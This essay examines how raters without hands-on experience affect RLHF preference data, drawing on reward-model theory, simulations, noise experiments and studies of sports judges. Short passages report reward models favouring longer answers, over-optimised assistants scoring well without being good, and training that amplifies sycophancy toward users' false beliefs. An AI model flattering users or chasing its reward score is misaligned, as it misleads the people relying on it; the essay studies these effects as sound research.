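# Raters who judge AI answers about tasks they have never done

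## How ratings train a model, and what a rater may lack

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on people's opinions of their answers. A rater, also called an annotator or labeler, reads a request and two possible answers and marks the better one, a judgement known as a preference comparison. Developers collect large numbers of these comparisons and use them to steer what the chatbot writes for everyone else. People ask chatbots about tax forms, rashes, feeding four on very little money, and washing a parent who no longer understands why washing matters, and no pool of raters has experience with all of these. It is hard to tell whether that harms the data, because the answer depends partly on what the developers wanted from the rater, which they seldom say.

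### From a choice to a score

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. At this stage it continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method of that name (RLHF), gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the raw model supplied George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. To fix this, developers train the model on sample questions with good answers, after which it replies like an assistant. They use human comparisons in the next stage.

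The half-trained model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the one they prefer. Some companies also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of perhaps eight points, but they commonly reduce the reply to A or B before training on it. The developers then use many of these choices to train a second model, called the reward model. It is usually a copy of the assistant with a small part added at the end, so that it outputs a single number, a score for the answer, instead of words.

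The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give answers A and B an even chance of being picked. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. Suppose the model scored B 2 points above A. If the rater picks B, the penalty is about 0.13 and the model changes little. If the rater picks A, the penalty is about 2.13, and training adjusts the model's internal settings to narrow the gap. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

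The formula has no term for who the rater was or why she chose as she did. A choice of A counts the same whether she made it because she has done the job for years or because the answer had tidy headings. The reward model learns which features of a text tend to go with winning, then uses them to score answers that no person has ever rated. This makes it useful, but it also means that raters' habits can affect scores far beyond the comparisons they came from. Lambert lists a preference for long answers and for certain kinds of formatting among the habits that have spread this way.

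In the last stage, the assistant writes many answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score only approximates human judgement. If developers optimize for it too strongly, they get answers that score well without being good, so they usually add a constraint that keeps the assistant close to its earlier version.

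In Lambert's account, comparisons work so well partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, so a rater who could never have produced the answer can still be worth paying. That intuition seems right for a limerick, but it is much less obvious for advice on bathing a frightened man, where spotting the better answer may take most of the knowledge needed to write it. Raters also judge each answer only against the other one on the screen, so even when both are poor, one is still rated better.

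### Where people still rate in 2026

When RLHF first worked on language models, human data was the only practical option, but that is no longer true. Language models now write most of the sample answers for the earlier stage. For mathematics, code and similar work, developers can have a program check the result and reward the assistant for being correct. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a large open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, a single training stage of this kind covers software engineering, search, mathematics, safety and chat. Developers also use LLM judges, which are language models that do the rater's job, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria for the answer). Price is a major reason for these changes. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading AI model costs under a cent.

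No program can check whether advice about a shower is good, and the models that judge such answers in place of people have often learned from people. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judging model trained on HelpSteer3, which includes human comparisons, along with some visitor votes from Arena, a public website for comparing anonymous chatbots, and some machine-made safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a judge trained with the HelpSteer3 method. The judge writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them, and its verdicts are used to train the assistant. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a judge that scores each answer separately against a rubric, but the reinforcement learning stage still uses ordinary preference comparisons and aims to recover the order that people chose. A human choice can therefore influence the assistant indirectly,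 through a model that has generalised from it.

People still provide new comparisons too. Anthropic reports in the system card for its model Claude Opus 5 that workers from data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The public doesn't know how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from machines, though Lambert reports that leading companies treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

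He also offers a rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while machine-made comparisons have little noise but a lot of bias. Noise here means error that goes in either direction and averages out over many votes. The rule sounds reasonable when the raters are varied. But if everyone who rates a certain kind of answer lacks the same experience, their mistakes could easily lean the same way, and the human data would then be biased too.

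### Three things a rater may lack

"Inexperienced" is a loose word for what is missing, since a person can know about a task in quite different ways.

Trained expertise is knowledge that a course of study or a profession has certified. A geriatrician, a doctor who specialises in old age, has it for dementia but may never have coaxed a frightened man out of his pyjamas. Performance experience comes from having done the task oneself. An agency worker three months into the job, with two days of induction, may have given a couple of hundred showers without opening a textbook, but she goes home at six o'clock. Lived experience comes from having been in the situation over time and having lived with the consequences. A man whose wife has had dementia for eight years has it even if a paid aide has given her every shower, because he knows what the evening is like after a bad one.

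A rater may have performance experience, lived experience or a certificate alone, or more than one of them. A daughter who has bathed her father for six years has the first two but no certificate, while a retired nurse who looked after her own mother has all three. A general rater, whom the company recruited without regard to any of this, may have some of it by luck, but nobody will know whether they do.

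None of this experience guarantees good judgement, either. The daughter has bathed only one man. The geriatrician has seen hundreds of patients, but usually clothed and in short appointments. The agency worker never meets the families who gave up before they rang the agency.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a daughter asks a chatbot how to get her father to shower. He has dementia and has stopped washing, and every attempt to get him into the shower ends in shouting. Answer A gives her a firm schedule, with a shower at nine every morning, clean clothes laid out beforehand, the same short instruction each time, and no bargaining. Answer B tells her to drop the daily shower and wash him with a warm washcloth at whatever hour he tends to be calm.

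A general rater might prefer A because it answers the question. The user asked how to get him to shower, and A lists the steps in order, with times. B can look like giving up. Another general rater might prefer B because it sounds kinder. Either rater could be right, but both are judging the answers by how they read.

The geriatrician might notice that neither answer covers when the refusal began. A sudden change can have a medical cause, such as pain or an infection, which she would want to know about before anyone drew up a schedule. She might also consider the risk of an unsteady man falling on a wet floor, which counts against A, and whether a washcloth will keep his skin healthy, which matters for judging B.

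The agency worker would probably look at the part that A skips, the difficult ten minutes between laying out the clothes and having the man under running water. B also gives little detail about method. It omits heating the room first and keeping a towel over whatever part of him she is not washing.

Raters who have done a task can still disagree about which answer is better. The rater who bathed her own father for six years might read A and wonder whether a carer could still keep to its schedule on the fourth day, since someone would have to be at the bathroom door at nine every morning, rested and patient, for as long as the illness lasts. She might recognise that the daily shower was her own standard and never her father's. Or she might have found that routine was the one thing he could still hold on to, and choose A without hesitating.

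The example does not show that B is the better answer. That would take evidence about what happens to people with dementia and their carers under each approach. For training, all of these raters end up pressing A or B. Some interfaces have a box for notes, but the formula above does not include the geriatrician's point about when the refusal began. If most raters choose A because it is orderly, the reward model may well learn to score orderly plans higher, possibly even for requests that have nothing to do with washing. A model trained on those scores could then give a timetable to someone whose mother will not eat.

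### What "degraded" could mean

Calling the data degraded requires saying what good data would have looked like. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne (2026) argues that developers mean three different things when they ask for ratings, and mostly don't make clear which.

On the first view, which Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every case themselves. The researchers behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model and the template for much later work, wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They selected raters partly for agreement with them, with a soft cut-off of 75 percent. On this view, a good rating is the one the designers would have given. If they would have picked A, a rater who has never washed anybody and picks A has done the job properly, while the daughter with six years of experience who picks B has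 made an error. The complaint about ignorance then applies to the designers. Coyne allows one exception. The designers may want the model to get the facts right, and in that case they should choose raters who can track the facts, whether or not those raters think as they do.

On the second view, raters give the designers evidence they did not have, and it would be irrational to ignore it. Inexperience is a problem on this view. Which approach leaves the father cleaner and less frightened is a matter of fact that votes cannot change, and a rater who lacks the relevant knowledge is a less reliable judge of it. How much less reliable, and whether extra votes can make up for it, depends on how the raters' errors are distributed. Coyne lists first-hand knowledge, expertise and testimony as credentials for a rater who supplies evidence. In difficult contexts, he would give priority to people with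 the relevant expertise or judgement, and perhaps leave the others out.

His example of a factual question is whether a chatbot gives the right medication dose. He assigns it to the evidence model because the designers know no more about doses than the raters do. That is a fair reason for designers to defer to pharmacists, but a weak one for deferring to strangers, who may know no more than the designers. On this view, much therefore depends on the choice of raters.

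Judging a dose takes trained expertise. The framework does not separate that from the other two kinds of knowledge, but one passage comes close to describing lived experience. There, Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the theory that a person's social position affects what they can know, to suggest that people in a situation can often foresee harms that outsiders cannot. To collect this evidence, a developer needs a wide range of people more than a pool that matches the population. A proportional pool might contain only a few dementia carers, and a simple majority vote would then discard whatever they had noticed. Coyne similarly says that recruiting people for the different harms they can see and then averaging their judgements defeats the purpose.

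Evidence can also be about opinion. If the developers want to know whether most people would find Answer A disrespectful to the father, they are running a poll, and the respondents need no special qualification. General raters are the right people to ask, as long as they resemble the public. A pool of only carers would give a worse result.

The third view gives raters the authority to settle a question, whereas the evidence view has them report on it. It suits questions that no fact can decide and on which reasonable people disagree. In the shower case, that might be how far a chatbot should help a family press a man to wash when he keeps refusing. The raters' decisions bind the designers because of who the raters are, which makes them a sort of "mini-legislature" for everybody else, though nobody elected them and only the designers agreed to be bound by them. Their authority rests solely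 on being a random, representative sample of the population, so they don't need experience of the task, just as citizens can vote on how to fund a hospital without having run one. A developer who replaced them with geriatricians or experienced daughters might get wiser decisions, but would remove the reason for obeying them.

Someone could object that the general public is not in the bathroom, and that people with dementia and their carers have a stronger right to decide. Coyne leaves some room for this objection when he mentions the idea that small groups should have influence even where they are too few to earn a seat. But the objection is about who has the right to decide, so it would hold even if carers knew nothing that other people don't.

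A rater's choice between A and B may combine a guess about what works, a feeling about tone and a view on how hard to push an unwilling father. Instructions rarely help the rater to separate them. InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that they could not tell whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. He would split the judgement into parts and give each part its own raters, instructions and way of combining votes. Tone could follow the designers' taste, while people with reason to know would judge whether the washcloth works and a representative panel would judge how far to press the father. He accepts that this takes more computing, and that somebody still has to decide how much each part counts when they conflict.

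## What rater error does to a trained model, in theory

If ratings are evidence about which answer is better, inexperience matters to the extent that it makes a rater's choices worse evidence. Researchers have a standard way of writing this down. They add a number, β (beta), to the formula that links choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the true values of the two answers, which nobody observes directly, and β is the rater's reliability. Setting β to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model. A rater with a β of 0 picks at random, and as β grows she picks the better answer more consistently.

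Suppose answer A is better by 1 point. A rater with a β of 2 picks A 88 percent of the time, and a rater with a β of 0.5 picks it 62 percent of the time. If the gap were 6 points, the less reliable rater would pick A 95 percent of the time, so low reliability matters most when the answers are close in quality.

According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods use a single fixed β for the overall noisiness of human feedback. This is a strange assumption, because a person can judge some questions more reliably than others. A geriatrician might have a β of 2 when comparing answers about infections and 0.5 when comparing ways to undress a frightened man, while an agency care worker might have the reverse. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) therefore lets β depend on both the rater and the pair of answers. The expertise problem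 is that these βs are unknown, so the training algorithm has to estimate how reliable each rater is on each kind of question, and choose raters and questions accordingly.

Later data fit this picture. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked in two collections of real ratings for personal traits that predict how inconsistent a rater will be, and found almost none. Inconsistency seemed to depend on the combination of rater and subject.

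### Adding more votes

A developer who can't find reliable raters can have several unreliable ones judge each pair and take the majority vote. If five raters with a β of 0.5 vote independently, the majority is right 72 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for a single rater. With eleven raters, it is right 80 percent of the time. Matching the accuracy of one rater with a β of 2 takes about twenty-one of them, which is expensive at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per comparison.

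Raters can also be consistent, with a β of 2, but share a taste for something in the worse answer, perhaps its tidy headings or confident timetable. If that taste is worth 1.5 points to them, they see A's real lead of 1 point as a deficit of 0.5, and by the formula each has a 27 percent chance of choosing A. A majority of five such raters is right only 12 percent of the time.

| Raters | One vote right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 11 right |
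|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, no shared taste | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| β = 0.5, no shared taste | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| β = 2, shared taste of 1.5 points for the worse answer | 27% | 12% | 5% |

More votes reduce random error but worsen systematic error. Making raters more reliable, in the sense of a higher β, doesn't help with systematic error either. If the raters with the shared bad taste had a β of 0.5, each would be right more often, 44 percent of the time, because they would follow that taste less faithfully.

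A shared taste reverses the verdict only when it outweighs the real difference between the answers. If the taste were worth only 0.5 points, A would still look better, each rater would be right 73 percent of the time, and a majority of five would be right 88 percent of the time. Similarly, raters who all like tidy headings will still reject a tidy answer that is plainly dangerous.

Any positive β implies that raters do at least slightly better than chance, so it cannot describe raters who are usually wrong. Treating inexperience as a low β therefore assumes that inexperienced raters are less consistent but still right more often than not. That may be true for some tasks, but it is the point in dispute.

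Raters' errors can also be correlated without being biased in a fixed direction, for instance when a whole team misreads the same instruction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where each group shares an employer and working conditions and has an internal correlation of 0.1. A standard formula from survey sampling divides the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 votes carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Correlation alone does not bias the average, but it makes the average much less certain than it would be with 1,000 independent votes. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who rate AI answers.

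Developers don't always collect several votes on each pair. Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that the usual pipeline treats one vote per pair as enough. The averaging then happens inside the reward model, over many similar pairs, and the same arithmetic applies. Given plenty of data and a training formula that assumes a β of 1, raters with a β of 0.5 teach the reward model a gap of 0.5 points when the true gap is 1, so it ranks the answers correctly but underestimates the difference. The consistent raters with the shared taste teach it a gap of −1, which is the right size but favors the worse answer.

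### Sending each question to the rater who knows

In 2022, Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested how much a developer could gain by choosing the right rater for each question. They used PEBBLE, at the time a leading algorithm for learning from comparisons, on two simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The raters were four small programs that compared clips of movement. Each program had a region of the task where its β was highest, and outside that region its choices became more random.

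When PEBBLE picked a rater program at random for each comparison, its final scores averaged 396 on the cart task and 259 on the walking task, out of 1,000. When it always picked the program with the highest β for that comparison, the averages rose to 756 and 890.

There were only five runs of each version. On the cart task, the standard deviations were 338 and 334, almost as large as the gain, so chance could explain a good part of it. The walking result is much more reliable, with standard deviations of 186 and 95 against a gain of 631.

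Some comparisons fell outside every program's specialty. In the shower example, this might be a choice between an answer about infections and an answer about washcloths, where the geriatrician and the care worker each know half of what they need to judge the pair. The researchers tried to avoid such pairs by comparing similar clips. That alone lowered the cart score to 580, perhaps because the reward model learns little from very similar clips. When they also favoured pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, the scores were 794 and 939.

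The simulation is a fair demonstration that ignoring differences in expertise can harm training, but it made the problem easier than it is in practice. The researchers gave the algorithm each program's true β, which they acknowledge no developer could do with people. All four programs also used the same correct standard of performance and differed only in how noisily they applied it.

A follow-up the next year shows how much depends on that assumption. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) proved that if every rater's β is known, positive and finite, enough random questions will lead the learner to the true scores, however unreliable the raters are. They also found that the most reliable rater isn't always the most useful one to ask. A perfect rater picks the better of two restaurants every time, however small the difference. A rater who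 sometimes gets it wrong makes more mistakes when the difference is small, so her answers reveal something about its size. In their simulations, the best policy was to ask reliable raters first, to learn which option was better, and less reliable ones later, to learn by how much. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) later added the cost of asking each rater in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic bias, and the guarantee doesn't hold when raters are biased in this way.

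### Agreement as a substitute for expertise

Developers can't see β, but they can see whether raters agree. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), an Apple study presented at the AAAI conference, suggests that agreement is a poor substitute for β. The researchers recruited 2,033 people to watch pairs of clips of a simulated figure and choose the better example of standing, walking or running. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority choice became the label.

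The researchers then trained on three selections of 100 pairs from the first round, which were the pairs with the most agreement, a random sample, and the pairs with the least agreement. They scored the results relative to a figure trained directly on the task's own scoring rule, whose score was set to 1. For walking, the high-agreement pairs gave 0.56, the random sample 0.87 and the low-agreement pairs 0.49. The order was the same for standing, at 0.55, 0.66 and 0.44. For running, the high-agreement pairs scored slightly higher than the random sample, 1.08 to 1.01, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the high- and low-agreement selections shared 27 pairs, which makes the difference between them harder to see.

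Agreement also rose during training, while the crowd's labels became less useful. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Early on, figures trained by the crowd did about as well as figures trained by a program that always labelled correctly. After the last round they did worse, scoring 0.61 for standing against 0.96 for the program's figures. The figure the crowd trained to walk had learned to run instead, with both feet leaving the ground.

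These results are compatible with the 2022 simulation, because filtering for agreement changes which questions are left, whereas choosing an expert changes who answers them. Fifty people tend to agree when one clip is obviously better, and a model trained on obvious cases learns little about close ones. Raters can also agree and be wrong. Two raters with a β of 0.5 and no shared taste agree 53 percent of the time. Two raters with a β of 2 and the 1.5-point taste for the worse answer agree 61 percent of the time, though each of them is wrong on nearly three comparisons in four. A developer who hired the pair that agreed more would therefore get the less accurate pair.

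Agreement carries some information, since the low-agreement pairs gave the worst result on all three tasks. But discarding everything people disagree about can give worse results with language models too. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared ways of handling disagreement when training models to be less toxic. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, majority voting by 0.158, and using only the cases with full consensus by 0.039. Filtering for consensus also leaves less data, which may account for some of the difference.

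### What planted errors do to language models

Training a simulated figure to walk is very different from training a chatbot to give advice. Researchers have since added known amounts of error to the data used to train language models and their reward models.

Random errors do little damage at low rates. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with a quarter of their labels replaced by random ones scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, close to the score with clean data. The score was 0.757 with half the labels random and 0.532 with all of them random, which is about the same as guessing.

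Wu reversed labels, which is harsher than replacing them with random ones, since a random label is still right half the time. Reversing 16 percent of the labels halved the average gap between the scores a small reward model gave to winning and losing answers, and reversing 33 percent did the same in a larger model. A developer could easily miss this, because the usual check is accuracy, and reversing a tenth of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

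The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30 percent of pairs whose answers were closest in score, the signal nearly vanished, but it stayed largely intact when the reversed labels were on the 30 percent furthest apart. Raters who have never done the task probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where both answers sound sensible, so a modest overall error rate may understate the harm.

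Even a reward model trained on pure noise tended to give longer answers higher scores. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39 as the share of reversed labels rose to half, which leaves no information about which answer people preferred. If raters can't tell good advice about bathing from bad, the reward model may well favor longer answers in the same way. Wu then had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained on pure noise did no better than a random pick, although the scores of its chosen answers kept rising as the number of options grew.

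Systematic error is more damaging. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) measured its effect in *BA-DPO* by giving simulated raters a preference unrelated to quality. They ended each answer with a signature whose first name American studies have linked to women or men, and to black or white people. Sixty simulated raters then voted, and most favoured women's names and names associated with black people. Before training, the language model chose each kind of name about half the time. After training with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, it chose women's names with probability 0.96 and names associated with black people with probability 0.99.

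The second figure is more striking because a third of the raters leaned the other way on race. When two answers differed only in the name, raters preferred the one with the favoured group's name about two-thirds of the time. After training, the model favoured it almost every time. The result also held for a model sixteen times larger.

Ferrara and colleagues also proved that such a taste can't be detected from the votes alone. If every rater gives the same bonus to a feature, the votes look the same as they would if the feature really made answers better. Comparing raters can show which of them favour the feature more, but not how much the whole group overrates it. A method designed to handle disagreement between groups removed only 4 to 18 percent of the shift. The researchers' own correction removed 81 to 95 percent, but only because they specified which feature to discount. To apply it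 to care plans, a developer would have to know already that raters overrate orderliness, and be able to detect orderliness in a text. The researchers suggest that a small set of judgements from people known to be free of the bias could supply the missing baseline. For care advice, those people might be experienced carers, if they don't have a different bias of their own.

Training enlarges a small bias in the ratings because it repeatedly rewards the higher-scoring answer. In the idealised mathematics, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference in their scores and λ is the strength of the constraint that keeps the assistant close to its earlier version. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk take a pair of answers that would have split raters evenly and suppose that a bias shifts the vote to 53 percent for one of them. The reward model then learns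 a gap of about 0.12. With λ at 0.1, training makes the odds of the favoured answer over the other more than three times what they would have been without the bias.

Not every bias grows in this way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training increases sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. Training that changes the assistant only slightly makes sycophancy more common if, among the answers the assistant already writes, agreeing ones score higher on average than correcting ones. If the assistant almost never writes agreeing answers, training has little to amplify. They wrote prompts containing a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Choosing the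 top-scoring answer from increasingly large batches increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

### How inexperience could produce a shared error

The planted tastes in these experiments were arbitrary, and inexperienced people might not share any taste, though there are plausible ways they could. For example, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a rater who holds the same misconception as the user will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. If most people who have never cared for someone with dementia believe that such patients refuse to wash out of stubbornness, their votes would favour answers that treat the refusal as stubbornness.

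Raters may also misjudge what will happen after the part they can see. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car that can reach the same place by a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who assumes that the car will drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, but if the trained car drives badly, her choice sends it over the edge. On this theory, raters judge an action partly by how well they expect the machine to carry on from there, and the ideal rater's expectations would match what the machine can actually do after training.

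Under simplifying assumptions, including noiseless choices, if the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained model loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before it. With γ at 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 point can cause a loss of up to 10, because the loss may recur at every later step.

They tested the idea on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares, using simulated raters and a machine that made a fixed share of its moves at random. When half its moves were random, raters who assumed none were trained it to an average score of −8.45, and raters who assumed the right amount trained it to −7.36. Overestimating the randomness also lowered scores. A machine with no random moves scored 7.92 with raters who expected none and 3.47 with raters who expected half its moves to be random. The correct assumption didn't always produce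 the best score, since a machine with 10 percent random moves did best under raters who assumed none.

The researchers then tested whether people's beliefs affect their choices. Some participants watched a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well, others watched one of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group watched no video. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving in the same set of clips. Those who saw the crash favoured caution more than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed clearly from those who saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people in each group and included only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

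The theory concerns the model's abilities, but a person has to carry out a chatbot's advice. A rater comparing the nine o'clock shower schedule with the washcloth has to imagine the daughter following the advice. Someone who has never washed a reluctant adult may overestimate how long she could keep the schedule up. If most raters wrongly prefer the schedule for this reason, asking eleven of them instead of five will make it more likely to win.

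## Judges outside AI who had and had not done the task

Psychologists have tested whether people underestimate tasks they have never done by comparing those who only watched a task with those who also had hands-on experience of it. Sports scientists have compared judges who can perform the move they are scoring with judges who can't. Nobody in these experiments rated a chatbot's answer, and some of the results apply to preference comparisons much better than others.

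### Watching a task and trying it

Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, ran six experiments with 2,225 people on how watching a task affects people's confidence that they can do it. In one experiment, 1,003 people estimated their chances of pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes at the first attempt, on a scale from 1 (no chance) to 7 (certain). Without any practice, people who had watched a video of the trick once gave an average rating of 3.12, while those who had watched it twenty times gave 3.91.

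In three further experiments, Kardas and O'Brien compared what people expected to achieve after one viewing or twenty with what people did achieve.

| Task | Expected, 1 viewing | Expected, 20 viewings | Achieved, 1 viewing | Achieved, 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart (0 to 100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk (marked from 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game (0 to 100 percent) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

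Watching twenty times raised expectations for every task, but the changes in performance were small enough to be due to chance. For the darts, one group predicted and another threw, while the dancers and the game players predicted their own results. People who watched the moonwalk only once predicted the quality of their own attempts fairly accurately, so a little watching does not necessarily mislead people.

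The effect depended on seeing what the performer did. When the researchers cropped the tablecloth video to show only the table and dishes, watching it twenty times made people feel they had learned hardly more than watching it once did.

In the last experiment, visitors to a Chicago museum watched someone juggle three bowling pins twenty times and rated how much they had learned. Some of them then got a little experience of the task by holding the pins for a minute without juggling, and their rating fell from 3.06 to 2.23 on a 7-point scale. The rating barely changed among people who spent the minute writing out how the juggler did it or reading the pins' weight and measurements.

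Raters of chatbot answers mostly read, and reading had a different effect from watching. In the tablecloth experiment, some people got written instructions instead of the video. Reading them for a minute did not make people significantly more confident than reading them for five seconds (3.14 against 3.01). So a rater who has read hundreds of answers about bathing someone won't necessarily come to think it is easy. She may already have thought so, perhaps from seeing a good nurse do it. If so, the juggling result suggests that more text won't easily change her mind, though Kardas and O'Brien leave open whether a description of how the task feels would work better than measurements.

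Those studies asked people about their own abilities, whereas a rater has to judge something that another person will do. Wald and O'Brien (2022), in *Repeated exposure to success harshens reactions to failure*, tested judgments of other people in eight experiments, with tasks that included a dance move and a drawing. According to their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people watched someone succeed at a task either once or twenty times, and then everyone saw the same failure by somebody else. Repeated watching made the task look easier, and those who had watched the success twenty times agreed more strongly that the person who failed should have done better.

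In *Clueless Critics*, an earlier report of four experiments by Wald and O'Brien, judges were also harsher when they believed the failed dancer had watched the successful video twenty times, even though watching doesn't make people better dancers. In the drawing experiment, people saw an expert draw a hand, then looked at someone's poor attempt and chose a bonus of up to ten cents for that person. They then tried the drawing themselves, mostly did badly, and set the bonus again, this time more generously.

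The drawing experiment gives some support to the idea that raters should try a task before judging it, but it is weak evidence that trying the task improves their judgement. People became kinder after drawing, but there was no comparison group who simply looked again, and some people might have softened without drawing. There is also no correct bonus for a bad drawing of a hand, so the experiment can't show whether the kinder judgements were better or worse.

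A preference comparison also removes some of this problem. A rater who thinks bathing a parent is easy may take a point off both answers for giving it too much attention, which leaves her choice between them unchanged. Her misjudgement matters when one answer requires more of the carer than the other, as the nine o'clock schedule does.

### Judges who can perform the move

Sport allows a stricter test, because researchers can check a judge's score against one that experts worked out slowly from replays. *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating*, a review by Pizzera (2015), describes her own experiment in which 58 gymnastics judges scored videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Judges who could perform the skill themselves came closer to the reference scores than those who couldn't. This ability explained 26 percent of the variation in the judges' accuracy.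 Adding general gymnastics experience, time spent watching or judging experience did not improve the prediction of accuracy.

This is the best evidence from sport that performance experience helps a judge separately from practice at judging. Years of other gymnastics did not substitute for being able to do the specific skill being judged. But the result is a correlation. Judges were not randomly assigned to learn the skill, and those who could do it may have differed in other ways, such as age or the quality of their early coaching.

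A later experiment on the vault found no such advantage. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* (Ziv, Lidor and colleagues, 2020) describes it in a review of twelve studies that tracked officials' eyes. Fifteen judges with a high licence and twenty with a low one scored videos of a handspring with half turns. The high-licence judges were more accurate, but judges who had performed the skill were no more accurate than those who had not. Those who had performed it fixed their eyes on more points, and more often on the gymnast's legs. An experiment with 35 judges could easily miss a modest benefit, so this one casts some doubt on the beam result but does not refute it.

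Practice at judging itself seems to matter. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making*, tested 49 judges of aerobic gymnastics. One group had judged for 14.5 years on average and the other for 2. The experienced group scored the execution of moves correctly 8 percentage points more often, and their difficulty 10 points more often. These judges were also 14 years older on average, so age could account for some of the difference.

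Yin and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty with that result. The experienced group came from the same profession as the three international judges who had supplied the correct scores, so some of the group's advantage may come from sharing the profession's conventions. Similarly, if geriatricians write the answer key for advice about care, other geriatricians will tend to look like accurate raters even where the profession is wrong.

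In *Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas separated the ability to do a task from experience judging it more sharply than the other researchers did. They recruited 23 licensed judges who averaged eight years of experience but had never been able to do a handspring on the vault, and 23 sports students who could do the handspring but had never judged gymnastics. Both groups scored the same 20 vaults from 0 to 8. The students' scores were about a point lower on average, but the two groups' scores put the vaults in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean an identical order).

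For preference comparisons, the order of the vaults matters more than the missing point, and people who had done the task put them in largely the same order as people trained to judge it. The correlation is between group rankings, however, and two individuals would probably agree less. Heinen and colleagues also did not include people with neither kind of experience, who might have put the vaults in much the same order. If so, the agreement would be little evidence of the value of either kind of experience.

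Other studies did include people who had only watched. In an experiment that Pizzera describes, people watched clips of football players falling and decided whether each was a foul or a dive. A panel determined the correct answers using replays from several angles. Referees and skilled players were the most accurate. The researchers also recruited football fans who used wheelchairs, to find people who had watched a lot of football without playing it. These fans did no better than novices. When people had to spot whether a pole vaulter had illegally steadied the bar, athletes were about as accurate as judges, and spectators were less accurate than either. Some of the judges had once been athletes themselves, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of judging experience from that of athletic experience very well.

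But having played a sport is not always enough to judge it well. One study in the review by Ziv and colleagues compared elite rugby referees, trainee referees and experienced players who had never refereed, with nine people in each group. Everyone watched scrums, in which two packs of forwards bind together and push, and decided whether to penalise anyone. Both groups of referees were more accurate than the players, who knew what a scrum feels like but not how a referee decides what to penalise.

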